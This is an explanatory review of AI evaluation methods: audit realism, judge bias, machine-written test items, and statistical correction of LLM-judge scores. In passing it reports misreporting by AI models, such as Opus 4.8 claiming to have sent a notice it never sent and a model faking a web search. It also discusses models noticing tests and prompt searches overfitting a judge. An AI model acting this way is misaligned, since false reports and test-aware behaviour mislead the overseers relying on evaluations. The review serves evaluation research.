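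They checked whether the gains depended on a single judge. GPT-5.5 judged the coding transcripts from Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judged those from GPT-5.5. Critique refinement and DISH each still beat ordinary Petri, and the combination still came first, although the win rates and the order of the two methods changed with the judge. This is reasonable evidence that the gains don't come from a quirk of one judge model. However, the check covered only two targets and only the coding scenarios, and the two judges may well use similar criteria for what real use looks like.

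One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts for how clearly the target said it was being tested. The ratings correlated at 0.80 with the average of the two judges' scores, and they were lower with critique refinement than without it for all four targets. But the researcher read the judges' scores and explanations while rating, which could have increased the agreement. The sample also included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged. No person compared test transcripts with real ones or checked the scores for concerning behaviour.

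Ahlqvist and colleagues also used held-out transcripts to test whether the extra computing power would have been better used on longer audits. They let the auditor go back and try alternative versions of the conversation, then picked the most realistic one. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen version had a win rate of 25.8% on the real transcripts used to choose it. When they chose with half of the real transcripts and scored with the other half, the win rate was 17.6%, compared with 8.9% for an ordinary audit and 27.8% for critique refinement. For Opus 4.8, the win rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the ordinary audit's 2.0%, so the apparent gain was noise.

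This is a clear measurement of sampling overfitting, and it shows how large the effect can be with only 20 comparisons per transcript. It can't detect judge overfitting, because the same model judged both halves. Critique refinement is less vulnerable to this kind of sampling error, because its loop never compares a draft with the real transcripts used for the final score. Its main risk is overfitting to the judge.

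### A fragile measure

The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In a small experiment in spring 2026, researchers had two judges compare ten Petri transcripts with ten real ones from WildChat, in both orders. Both judges favoured the transcript shown second, a form of position bias. Moving the Petri transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5.

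The researchers also had the judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10. Every real transcript had a higher average rating than every test transcript, which implies a 0% win rate for the test transcripts. When the transcripts were compared in pairs, with the order balanced, the test transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

Balancing the order doesn't fully remove the effect of position. Suppose a judge identifies the test correctly except on a share *p* of pairs, where it just picks the second transcript. Swapping the order then changes the win rate by *p*, and the balanced win rate is *p*/2 instead of 0. With the observed shifts, this would produce a win rate of 3.5% to 4.5% for Opus 4.5, most of the observed figure, and 15% to 22% for Sonnet 4.5, about half of the observed figure. Anything that makes a judge less decisive therefore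 pushes a low win rate up towards 50%, whether or not the scenario has become more believable.

This matters for the rise from 4.6% to 32.8% with real materials, because Sonnet 4.5 was the judge there too. A pilot run of the small experiment used transcripts the auditor had written with the same kind of library. Opus 4.5 identified the test in all 50 pairs, even when the test transcript was in the favoured second position.

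Ten real transcripts are too few to settle the matter. They were also chats, while the tests were coding sessions with tool calls, so the judges could have recognised the tests by format alone. The implied 0% depends on counting even a small difference between average ratings as a certain win. Separate ratings can also be wrong, since Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests.

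Putting real transcripts through the same comparison gives a baseline for the win rate. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. The original sessions had a win rate of 43% against a separate set of real sessions, so the level to match was 43% rather than 50%. The continuations reached 42%, while scenarios written from scratch reached 29%.

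The result is encouraging, but the realism check used only ten original sessions, and part of each continuation was genuine text. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may also have been easier to fool than the four judges in the main critique-refinement experiment, where ordinary Petri audits won only 1% to 14% of pairs. That comparison is loose, because those judges were given different scenarios and different real transcripts. Lim and Neo faced the same trade-off as the other teams. In one scenario, the target was supposed to find a colleague's login details, but in several runs it never ran a command that would have revealed them.

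### From looking real to predicting real use

These experiments show that scenarios can become harder for a judge to tell from real use, but none of them counted the same behaviour in both the scenarios and real use, so they don't show that a target behaves the same way in both.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, did make that comparison, using a different kind of test. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the model's release, the same judge counted them in real traffic. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how precise the predictions were, because the rates differ so widely that predictions several times too high or too low can still correlate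 well on that scale.

For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. The worst prediction was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, even though the simulations started from real conversations.

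They also simulated tools for coding agents, and used a judge to compare simulated and real continuations of the same session. Giving the simulator access to the original session, the code and past tool results raised its win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. They alternated between improving the simulator's prompt and the judge's, so the judge kept changing and was harder to overfit. The 49.5% is meaningful because GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulated sessions and in its real ones.

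Petri's most dramatic scenarios can't be checked against such records, because nobody has let a model run a power station and counted its mistakes. The refined audits also found more everyday behaviour. For example, Opus 4.8 told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, when it had no email tool and had only written a file. Developers could count false reports like this in real traffic for several released models, then see whether refined audits predict the differences between the models better than ordinary audits do.

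## Machine-written items compared with human-written ones

A developer can test a question more directly than they can test a simulated power station, by giving the question to many test takers and recording who gets it right. The resulting statistics don't depend on what a person or a model thinks of the wording, so they allow a fairer comparison between machine-written and human-written questions.

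### Judging items by the answers they get

The two main statistics are an item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test takers from weak ones. A simple measure of difficulty is the share of test takers who answer correctly, with a lower share meaning a harder item. One way to calculate discrimination is to rank the test takers by their scores on the other items, then subtract the weaker half's success rate on this item from the stronger half's.

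Suppose six models take the developer's test on correlation and causation. The table gives their scores on 20 older items and their results on four new ones, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Older items (of 20) | Ice-cream item | Baseball item | Garden item | Item with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
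| D | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Share correct** | | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| **Discrimination** | | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The baseball item is a clearly written question about a batting average, with a correct answer key. It is exactly as difficult as the garden item, but answering it correctly depends on knowing the rules of baseball, which has little to do with causal reasoning. The ice-cream item has zero discrimination because every model answers it correctly. A judge that reads only the text could reasonably give both the baseball and ice-cream items top marks.

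An item with the wrong answer key looks hard, but its discrimination is negative because strong models choose the correct answer and are marked wrong. A search that rewards discrimination would drop it.

An item's discrimination depends on which models take the test. The ice-cream item might separate models well in a weaker group. A developer may also want to keep an item that every safe model should pass, even if it discriminates poorly. Discrimination only shows that an item agrees with the rest of the test, so if the 20 older items all reward recall, another recall item will discriminate well.

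School testing programmes usually estimate both statistics by fitting a curve to each item:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

Here θ is the pupil's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. With *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, a pupil with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and one with θ = −1 has a 27% chance. With *a* = 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, so the item does little to distinguish the stronger pupil from the weaker one.

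Differential functioning occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. The baseball item would probably favour American pupils over Polish pupils who reason equally well. Test makers also check whether scores agree with an outside criterion, such as an established test. None of the other checks uses evidence from outside the test.

### Valid but easier

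In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use his guitar. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. Both tests have companion versions with small edits, many of which change the answer, to catch models that rely on surface cues.

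One of the researchers revised the prompts by hand, checking 16 outputs at a time against the original writing guidelines. The instructions given to the human writers worked poorly as prompts. In the final versions, the model went through several steps and wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers used the first that passed a series of checks by a model. In larger samples, the same researcher found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. All 16 of the DROP questions in the small sample had been valid. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would produce that result about 15% of the time, and trying several prompts makes a lucky result more likely.

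Sixteen language-technology researchers compared generated and human-written material side by side. For CondaQA, they judged 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones valid, a difference of two questions out of 31. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%, a difference of one question out of 32. They therefore judged the generated and human-written sets about equally valid.

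Models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score out of 100 for how closely a model's words match the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
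| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. The ranking of models also changed. GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones, so a developer would reach a different conclusion about which model is best depending on the version used. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained less than average on CondaQA, so the gap there doesn't come from a model recognising its own work.

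The gaps probably overstate the difference in difficulty. Gill and colleagues used a generated question only if a researcher had found it valid and at least two of three annotators agreed on its answer. They don't describe the same screening for the human-written questions. People answer 91.9% of CondaQA's questions correctly. If the other 8.1% are flawed and the models failed all of them, removing them would raise the models' average from 74.1 to 80.6, almost the score on the generated set. The human-written DROP questions in the comparison seem to have been unusually hard. On the larger collection they came from, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, which would reduce the gaps to 7 and 4 points.

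Even a small gap in difficulty complicates the idea that a high judge score hides an invalid item. The machine-written questions followed the guidelines, and people considered them at least as valid as the human-written originals. A judge that scored them highly for following the guidelines would have been right, but the guidelines don't measure how well a question exposes a model's weaknesses. Gill and colleagues suspect that the steps and filters they added to make the questions valid may also have made them easier, whereas human writers interpret instructions loosely and sometimes add a twist.

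Machine-written questions can be difficult. The search in *BenchEvolver* rewarded difficulty, and the programming problems it produced were harder than the human-written ones it started from, even for models not used in the search. Generating questions is also much cheaper than paying people to write them, though checking them still costs money. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for the 1,242 human answers they used to remove ambiguous questions.

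### A field test with 1,201 pupils

TIMSS is an international test of mathematics and science run by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA). For an IEA research project, described in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write items in Polish for ten-year-olds. Experienced teachers, five for each subject, rated 160 generated items mixed with 40 real TIMSS items. The researchers then gave pupils a partly new set of generated items, again mixed with real ones.

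The teachers considered the generated items nearly as correct as the real ones but less useful. In mathematics, they called 66% of the TIMSS items ready to use, compared with 46% to 63% of the generated ones, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. In science, they called 58% of the TIMSS items and 39% to 51% of the generated ones ready to use. The teachers also found the generated items less attractive. Some had obvious faults, such as a sum that listed the correct answer twice, or a question asking which device uses electricity that offered both a refrigerator and a car as options.

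The teachers' ratings were an unreliable reference measure. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a science item was ready to use was only 0.20. On average, they judged that 80% of the real multiple-choice science items had exactly one correct answer, a lower rate than for any group of generated items, even though the real items had already been through expert review and trials.

For the field test, the team removed duplicates and items with obvious errors but did not reword the remaining generated items. In autumn 2024, pupils in southern Poland each answered some of the 192 items, half of which were generated. The team marked items as poor discriminators if *a* was below 0.5, as too easy if *b* was below −2, and as too difficult if *b* was above 2.

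| Fault | Real TIMSS items (95) | Generated items (96) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 0 | 4 |
| Low discrimination | 6 | 11 |
| Too easy | 4 | 14 |
| Too difficult | 1 | 18 |
| A wrong option that almost nobody chose | 23 | 16 |
| At least one fault of any kind | 37 | 55 |

The most common problem with the generated items was their difficulty. Asking for "challenging" items didn't reliably help, since in mathematics it produced more very easy items as well as more hard ones. Differential functioning was no worse than in the real test. In science, two real items and two generated ones favoured either boys or girls when ability was equal.

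The generated items did well on the outside criterion. The ability they measured correlated with the ability measured by the real TIMSS items at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. A set with many weak items can still rank pupils in much the same order, because the good items provide most of the information.

The field test also exposed duplication among the generated mathematics items. Two of them asked for the area of a rectangle measuring 8 cm by 5 cm. A pupil who could do one could usually do the other, so together they provided less information than two different questions should. A judge that rates items one at a time could not detect this and might give both full marks.

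Teachers had said that the generated mathematics items tended to be too easy and the science items too difficult, and the pupils' answers confirmed this. The teachers' ratings were much less useful for picking individual items. A third of the generated items in the field test came from the earlier batch, and the team had chosen them for their high ratings on correctness, difficulty and usefulness. The rest came from two newer prompts, and the team selected them without using expert ratings.

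| Generated items | Faulty in mathematics (of 16) | Faulty in science (of 16) | Total (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for high expert ratings | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Newer prompt, standard | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Newer prompt, "challenging" | 7 | 12 | 19 |

Selecting items by expert opinion did not reduce the overall number of faulty items. Two of the highly rated mathematics items had negative discrimination, meaning weaker pupils were more likely than stronger ones to get them right. In science, the highly rated set had one item that was too difficult, compared with seven and five in the other sets. But most of the overly difficult items were open-ended, and the highly rated set had only two open-ended items.

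This isn't a clean test of expert selection, because the highly rated items came from older prompts, and the older science prompts mistakenly contained definitions meant for mathematics. The comparison with TIMSS also favours the human-written items. Testing bodies discard items that perform badly in trials, so the TIMSS items had already passed a selection that the generated items were facing for the first time. GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models would probably make fewer of the obvious errors, but they may not be better at judging what ten-year-olds find difficult, which is a separate skill.

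### Safety questions that a judge preferred

In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on whether a model has dangerous inclinations, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. People wrote about a third of them, and language models wrote the rest. Two years later, a small research project used GPT-4o mini as an automated judge to rate the questions from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, and the human-written ones averaged 7.2.

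A simple classifier using embeddings of the power-seeking questions could identify whether a human or a model had written each one with 99% accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A developer could have judged the same model fairly safe or alarming, depending on which set they used.

That contrast may partly come from a labelling error. The researchers also found that the answer keys for some whole categories, including power-seeking, were reversed. They don't say whether they corrected the key before calculating the 88%. If they didn't, the true figure would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13. Other model-written questions had hints such as "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)" in the answer options. The average judge score was high despite these errors, so a mean score can reveal little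 about them.

Two sets of questions can differ in topic or layout and still measure the same inclination, so being easy to tell apart isn't a defect in itself. For example, all of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:". When the researchers generated new questions with a 2024 model and steered it towards the topics in the human-written set, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. The average difference in how models answered the two sets fell from between 14 and 23 points to 2 or 3. Much of the original contrast therefore came from the models and prompts used in 2022.

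Later evidence also suggests that judges are generous to generated items. In *STAIR-AIG*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) had one expert and four OpenAI models rate 24 machine-written critical-thinking items from 1 to 3. On the 18 multiple-choice items, the expert's average for overall quality was 2.22, and the models' averages ranged from 2.28 (o1-mini) to 2.82 (o3-mini). The expert found some items irrelevant to critical thinking or culturally insensitive. Because the study used only one expert and no human-written items, it can't show whether the judges preferred machine writing or were lenient with everything.

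### Do automated quality measures track real quality?

Developers could skip many field tests if automated checks on items predicted the items' statistics. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchBench*. They had six to eight AI models write 16,669 items in nine settings covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks, including a quality judge, removed 1,776 items, and a panel of at least ten models answered the rest, giving about 152,000 graded responses.

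Among the six models that wrote items for every setting, when a model had a higher rejection rate, its remaining items tended to be less discriminating on average (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many seemingly hard items are ambiguous or broken.

The evidence is weaker than the number of responses suggests, because the correlation rests on six points, one per writer. A correlation that strong would arise by chance nearly a fifth of the time. Without GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejections and the best discrimination, the correlation falls to −0.15. For the English computer-science questions, which had eight writers, the published figures give a correlation of about zero. The analysis also compares writers rather than items, so it doesn't show whether the checks rejected the questions that discriminated badly.

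A human audit of 146 items was inconclusive. At least one of the two raters found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%), whereas the automatic checks had removed 10.7% of all items. But the raters agreed only slightly on which items had fatal flaws, and they disagreed about ambiguity more than chance would predict.

Models that were good at answering questions weren't always good at writing them, and the correlation between the two skills was only 0.37. The best writer also varied by subject. Qwen3 Next ranked last overall but first for computer science in Chinese. In English computer science, the panel answered 85% to 91% of each writer's questions correctly, which leaves limited room to separate strong models from weak ones. Models didn't always do best on questions from their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.0% on its own questions and 88.1% on other models' questions, though it may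 just have written harder ones.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) deliberately damaged test tasks for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop to check whether automated quality measures would detect the damage. Each task describes what a customer wants and what the agent should do. A judge rated how well the expected behaviour fitted the customer's request and the company's policy, and identified the policy rules that the request would break.

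When the researchers swapped the expected behaviour between tasks, the judge's scores for fit fell steadily as the share of swapped tasks rose from 20% to 80%. Scores also fell when the judge assessed airline tasks against the shop's policy. In another test, task sets from strong models usually ranked above those from weak models, even when the judge was Gemini 2 Flash, which had written none of the tasks. One human annotator rated 50 tasks, and the resulting rankings correlated with the judges' at 0.32 to 0.67.

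These results show that the judges can detect gross errors, such as an expected behaviour taken from another task, which is usually nonsense. A search that already filters out nonsense needs a judge that can detect smaller faults. It is also risky to assume that stronger models write better tests, because they may just write the thorough, polished text that judges score highly. Koren and colleagues didn't check whether tasks with higher scores were better at separating good agents from bad ones.

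The automated judges gave the human-written airline tasks in τ³-bench, the corrected version of a widely used benchmark series, average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10 for how well the expected behaviour fit the request. Task sets written by two small Llama models scored about the same. Koren and colleagues explain that the human writers usually recorded only the right outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, while strong models spelled out every step. The judges were instructed to penalise missing steps. A prompt optimiser could therefore raise these scores by making the answer key longer, without changing what the agent has to do.

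Human-written tests have faults too. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and, as Koren and colleagues report, found widespread problems with construct validity, even in popular tests assembled by hand. An earlier version of τ-bench also contained flawed and ambiguous tasks. If a machine-written set ranks models differently from a human-written one, it might therefore be worse, or it might be correcting an old mistake, and telling which requires an outside criterion.

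### Generated items and optimised items

None of these studies used an automated search to rewrite items or prompts for a higher judge score. Most items were generated, with some selection afterwards.

| Items | What guided the writing or selection |
|---|---|
| CondaQA and DROP versions | A researcher revised the prompts by hand, and models filtered the questions |
| TIMSS-style items | The team revised the prompts by hand and chose a third of the items for high expert ratings |
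| Anthropic's 2022 safety questions | Models wrote most of them, with spot checks by people |
| Safety questions from 2024 | A judge discarded every question rated below 7 |
| *BenchBench* | Automatic checks and a judge removed faulty items |
| Customer-service tasks | No selection by judge score |

The 2024 safety questions come closest to optimisation. Discarding those rated below 7 raised the average judge score from 8.1 to 8.5, which is mild selection compared with picking the best of hundreds. To test the questions without relying on the judge's ratings, the researchers told a model to answer in the most power-seeking way and then in the least, and checked whether its choices changed, because a question that always gets the same answer can't reveal an inclination. The new questions did better than the 2022 ones in most categories and worse in some. The writing model and the prompts had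 also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge.

These studies describe the items that a search starts from, but they can't show how often a search overfits its judge. The faults they describe include some that a judge can easily miss, such as unsuitable difficulty, poor discrimination and near-duplicates. A search that scores items one at a time on clarity and correctness doesn't select against those faults, so they could remain after any number of rounds. It may well remove faults that a competent judge can see, such as repeated options and missing answers.

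These failure rates can't be assumed to hold for optimised items. If the judge rewards simple questions that follow the guidelines closely, a prompt search could make the loss of difficulty on CondaQA and DROP much worse. The search could instead reverse that loss if the score includes results from real test takers. Measuring the effect would require giving test takers items written with the same prompt before and after the search, which none of these studies did.

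## Checks that separate real gains from a flattered judge

After a search, a developer can run several checks without waiting for a field test. Each should compare items written with the original and optimised prompts, because a high final score alone doesn't show improvement. The examples below return to the developer with the questions on correlation and causation, who has raised the judge's average rating from 3.0 to 4.6.

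### New passages and new judges

The easiest check is to run both prompts on new passages and have the same judge rate the resulting questions. If the optimised prompt's average drops to 3.1, the search had fitted the old passages. Twenty passages are enough to reveal a drop that large but not one of a few tenths, because an average of twenty ratings is uncertain by about 0.4 either way if single ratings vary by about one point. In the audits of Claude Opus 4.8, a check of this kind showed that an apparent gain in realism was noise.

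Testing on new passages with the same judge misses judge overfitting, because the judge's biases carry over. A held-out judge can catch some of it for little more money. It should come from a different model family and have a separately written rubric, because two judges with the same rubric can both miss whatever it leaves out. If the search judge's average rises from 3.0 to 4.6 while the held-out judge's rises from 3.2 to 3.6, the held-out judge shows only a quarter of the gain. Some of the difference may be judge overfitting, but the held-out judge may also just use a narrower part of the scale. Having both judges compare old and new items in pairs, in both orders, avoids this problem.

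In the legal experiment and in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, much of the advantage carried over to other judges. But a bias that the judges share also carries over, and the check detects less of it the more their errors correlate. Wahi therefore recommends testing whether exploits get past a panel of judges, not only how well its members agree.

### The same content in another style

If a judge prefers elaborate answers, they may be better or the judge may simply like elaboration. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that ordinary comparisons can't settle which it is, however many the developer collects. Leaving aside the effect of position, their model of a judge comparing answers A and B is

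log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (style of A − style of B)

where style is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and *c* is the judge's taste for elaboration. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about *c*, even when the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

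The solution is to show the judge the same content in both styles, which cancels the quality terms and leaves only *c*. When Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, it preferred elaborate versions to plain ones and formatted versions to unformatted ones every time. Obvious padding counted against an answer, so a test that only added filler would have missed the bias. The strongest of the fifteen judges in their main experiment were close to neutral about elaboration, but the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from one set of answers each.

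The developer could apply this to the optimised questions by removing the confident explanations and headings from 50 of them and having the judge rate both versions. If the plain versions average 3.4, then 1.2 points of the 1.6-point gain depend on presentation. A person needs to confirm that the rewriting didn't change the content, which is uncertain in Su's reformatting test.

A large drop doesn't prove that a gain is false, because presentation sometimes correlates with quality. Xu and colleagues tested corrections for length bias in judges. On one part of LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs that includes attractive but worse answers, a correction fitted to human labels raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, where people rate longer summaries higher, a correction made without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries the method identified from 52% to 43%.

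### Polished items with nothing in them

The developer can also write control items that have every feature the judge seems to like but are useless as questions. A competent judge should fail them. A control for the school-garden question could keep the 212 schools, the precise percentages and the confident explanation, but offer three options that have no bearing on whether gardens raise scores.

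The share of such controls that the judge passes is a rough estimate of *b*, the share of flawed items that get through, in the earlier formula for pass rates. If the judge passes 27 of 30 controls, a 92% pass rate on the real items is almost no evidence of how many are sound. If it passes none, *b* could still be as high as 10%, and the judge may miss subtler faults, such as a second correct option.

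Evidence for this check is mostly indirect. The closest comes from LLMBar, where GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 94% of ordinary answer pairs but only 58% to 63% of pairs in two groups designed to make the worse answer attractive. Guessing would give 50%. The result shows that polish can mislead a judge, but not how often it does so during optimisation, because the worse answers were not empty and nobody had optimised them for GPT-4o mini.

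### Rules and executable tests

Rules take almost no compute to run, though someone has to write them. A rule that every figure in a question must appear in the passage would have rejected the question about 212 schools. Other rules can check that the options differ or recompute a numerical answer, as the programs that write coding problems do. Polished writing doesn't affect the result of these rules, but they catch only the faults their writers thought of.

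Rules can also reject good work. In the legal tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent had to quote the faulty part of a contract. A program scored the quotation by dividing the number of words it shared with the reference quotation by the number of words that appeared in either one, and any score below 0.5 failed. An agent that quoted only the 15 words that mattered from a 40-word reference would score 0.375 and fail, although a human reader would probably accept the answer.

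### Human ratings without labels

Human ratings take the most work. Raters should get items from the old and new prompts in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each item or how the judge scored it. If two raters each spend three minutes per item on 100 items from each prompt, the rating takes 20 hours in total.

A sample of 100 items from each prompt may be too small to detect a moderate gain. If people pass 60 of the original items and 71 of the optimised ones, the difference is 11 points, plus or minus 13. With 400 items from each prompt, the margin would shrink to between 6 and 7 points, but the work would take 80 hours.

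Human reviewers also miss problems. The teachers in the TIMSS project were poor at predicting which generated items would fail with pupils, so the developer still needs test takers to measure difficulty and discrimination. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on business decisions, warns that another group of raters would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available when a new model needs rating. The same people should therefore rate the old and new items in the same period.

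### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A developer who wants to know how many of 1,000 optimised items are sound can combine a small human sample with the judge's verdicts on the whole set. The method is called prediction-powered inference. In this example, the judge passes 92% of the 1,000 items, and people check 100 of them chosen at random:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
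| Judge passes | 69 | 24 | 93 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The judge passed 93 items in the sample and people passed 71, so the judge's rate was 22 points too high. Subtracting 22 from 92 gives a corrected rate of 70%. The general formula is

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all items + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) in the sample

with each verdict counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The method doesn't require any theory of why the judge makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average whatever the size of the two samples.

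Stanford AIMS Lab gives the margin of error. For 95% confidence, it is 1.96 times the square root of

variance of the judge's verdicts / 1,000 + variance of the differences / 100

The judge's verdicts have variance 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The differences are −1 for the 24 false passes, +1 for the 2 false fails and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.26 − 0.22² = 0.2116. The margin is 9 points, so the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the human sample, so having the judge rate another 10,000 items would hardly reduce it.

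The human sample needs to come from the final, optimised set. Suppose the developer had compared the judge with people before the search, on 100 items from the original prompt, and the judge had passed 60 while people passed 57. Subtracting those 3 points from the judge's pass rate on the optimised set would give 89%, which is 19 points too high. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes the general point that such corrections carry over only if the judge's errors stay stable. A search changes the errors because it keeps flawed items that the judge passes. For the same reason, comparing the old and new prompts requires a separate human sample for each.

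### How many human labels a judge can save

In this example the judge saved no human work, because the 71 passes out of 100 give an estimate of 71% with a margin of 9 points even without the judge. If the judge had made only 3 false passes and 2 false fails, and had passed 72% of the whole set, the margin would have been about 5 points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how large the saving can be. They consider every method that is right on average and treats the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts as a black box. With random sampling, none of these methods can make *n* human labels worth more than

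*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. Here ρ² is only 0.07, so 100 labels are worth at most 107.

Their main theorem, published at ICLR in 2025, applies to a judge that is right no more often than the system it evaluates. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. For an item-writing prompt, this means comparing how often the judge agrees with people to how often the writer produces a sound item. In the example, the judge agreed with people on 74 items and the writer produced 71 sound ones, so the theorem doesn't quite apply, but the general formula does.

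High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves labels either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reach any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100% without saving a single label. When they tested real judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the judges could more than halve the number of labels needed only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped slightly.

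The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a third as many mistakes as the writer, 100 labels could be worth up to 600. This could happen with some faults in questions, since noticing that two options are both correct may be easier than writing three good ones.

The later paper *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a sufficiently accurate judge, corrected with human labels, can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. This is consistent with the earlier limit, which still allows a small saving in human labels.

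*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that adding a judge to 100 human labels narrowed the margin of error by 16% to 20%. This gain is the expected size and is equivalent to about 42 to 56 extra human labels. Margins calculated from the judge alone were even narrower, but the true value fell outside them far too often.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. In the example, the judge would get a weight of about 0.4, and the estimate would be 71% with a margin just under 9 points. With very few labels, the correction can be worse than ignoring the judge, and the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels. With only 15, the margin would usually be too wide to decide whether to keep a prompt.

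### PROCTOR's safeguards

PROCTOR, the system that Vansh Wahi describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, builds checks into the search itself. Wahi developed it after incidents such as the emptied rubric and the copied answers. It divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, holds the files and applies edits.
- The Critic reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest wording.
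- The Optimizer drafts an edit, but has no tools.
- The Teacher, a model that reviews the draft, can reject it but can't rewrite it.

Mechanical checks run before the Teacher reads a draft, and the Teacher can't overrule them. They reject a draft that adds more than one example, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's format. They also normally reject a draft that changes more than two instructions. If a draft passes the checks and the Teacher's review, the Orchestrator applies it, reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

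Wahi's log of 13 rejections and reversals suggests that running an edit is much more informative than reading it. In six of the 13, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. At least two others are weak evidence of the edits' quality, because the edits broke the mechanical check's limit of one new example while the Optimizer's instructions allowed three.

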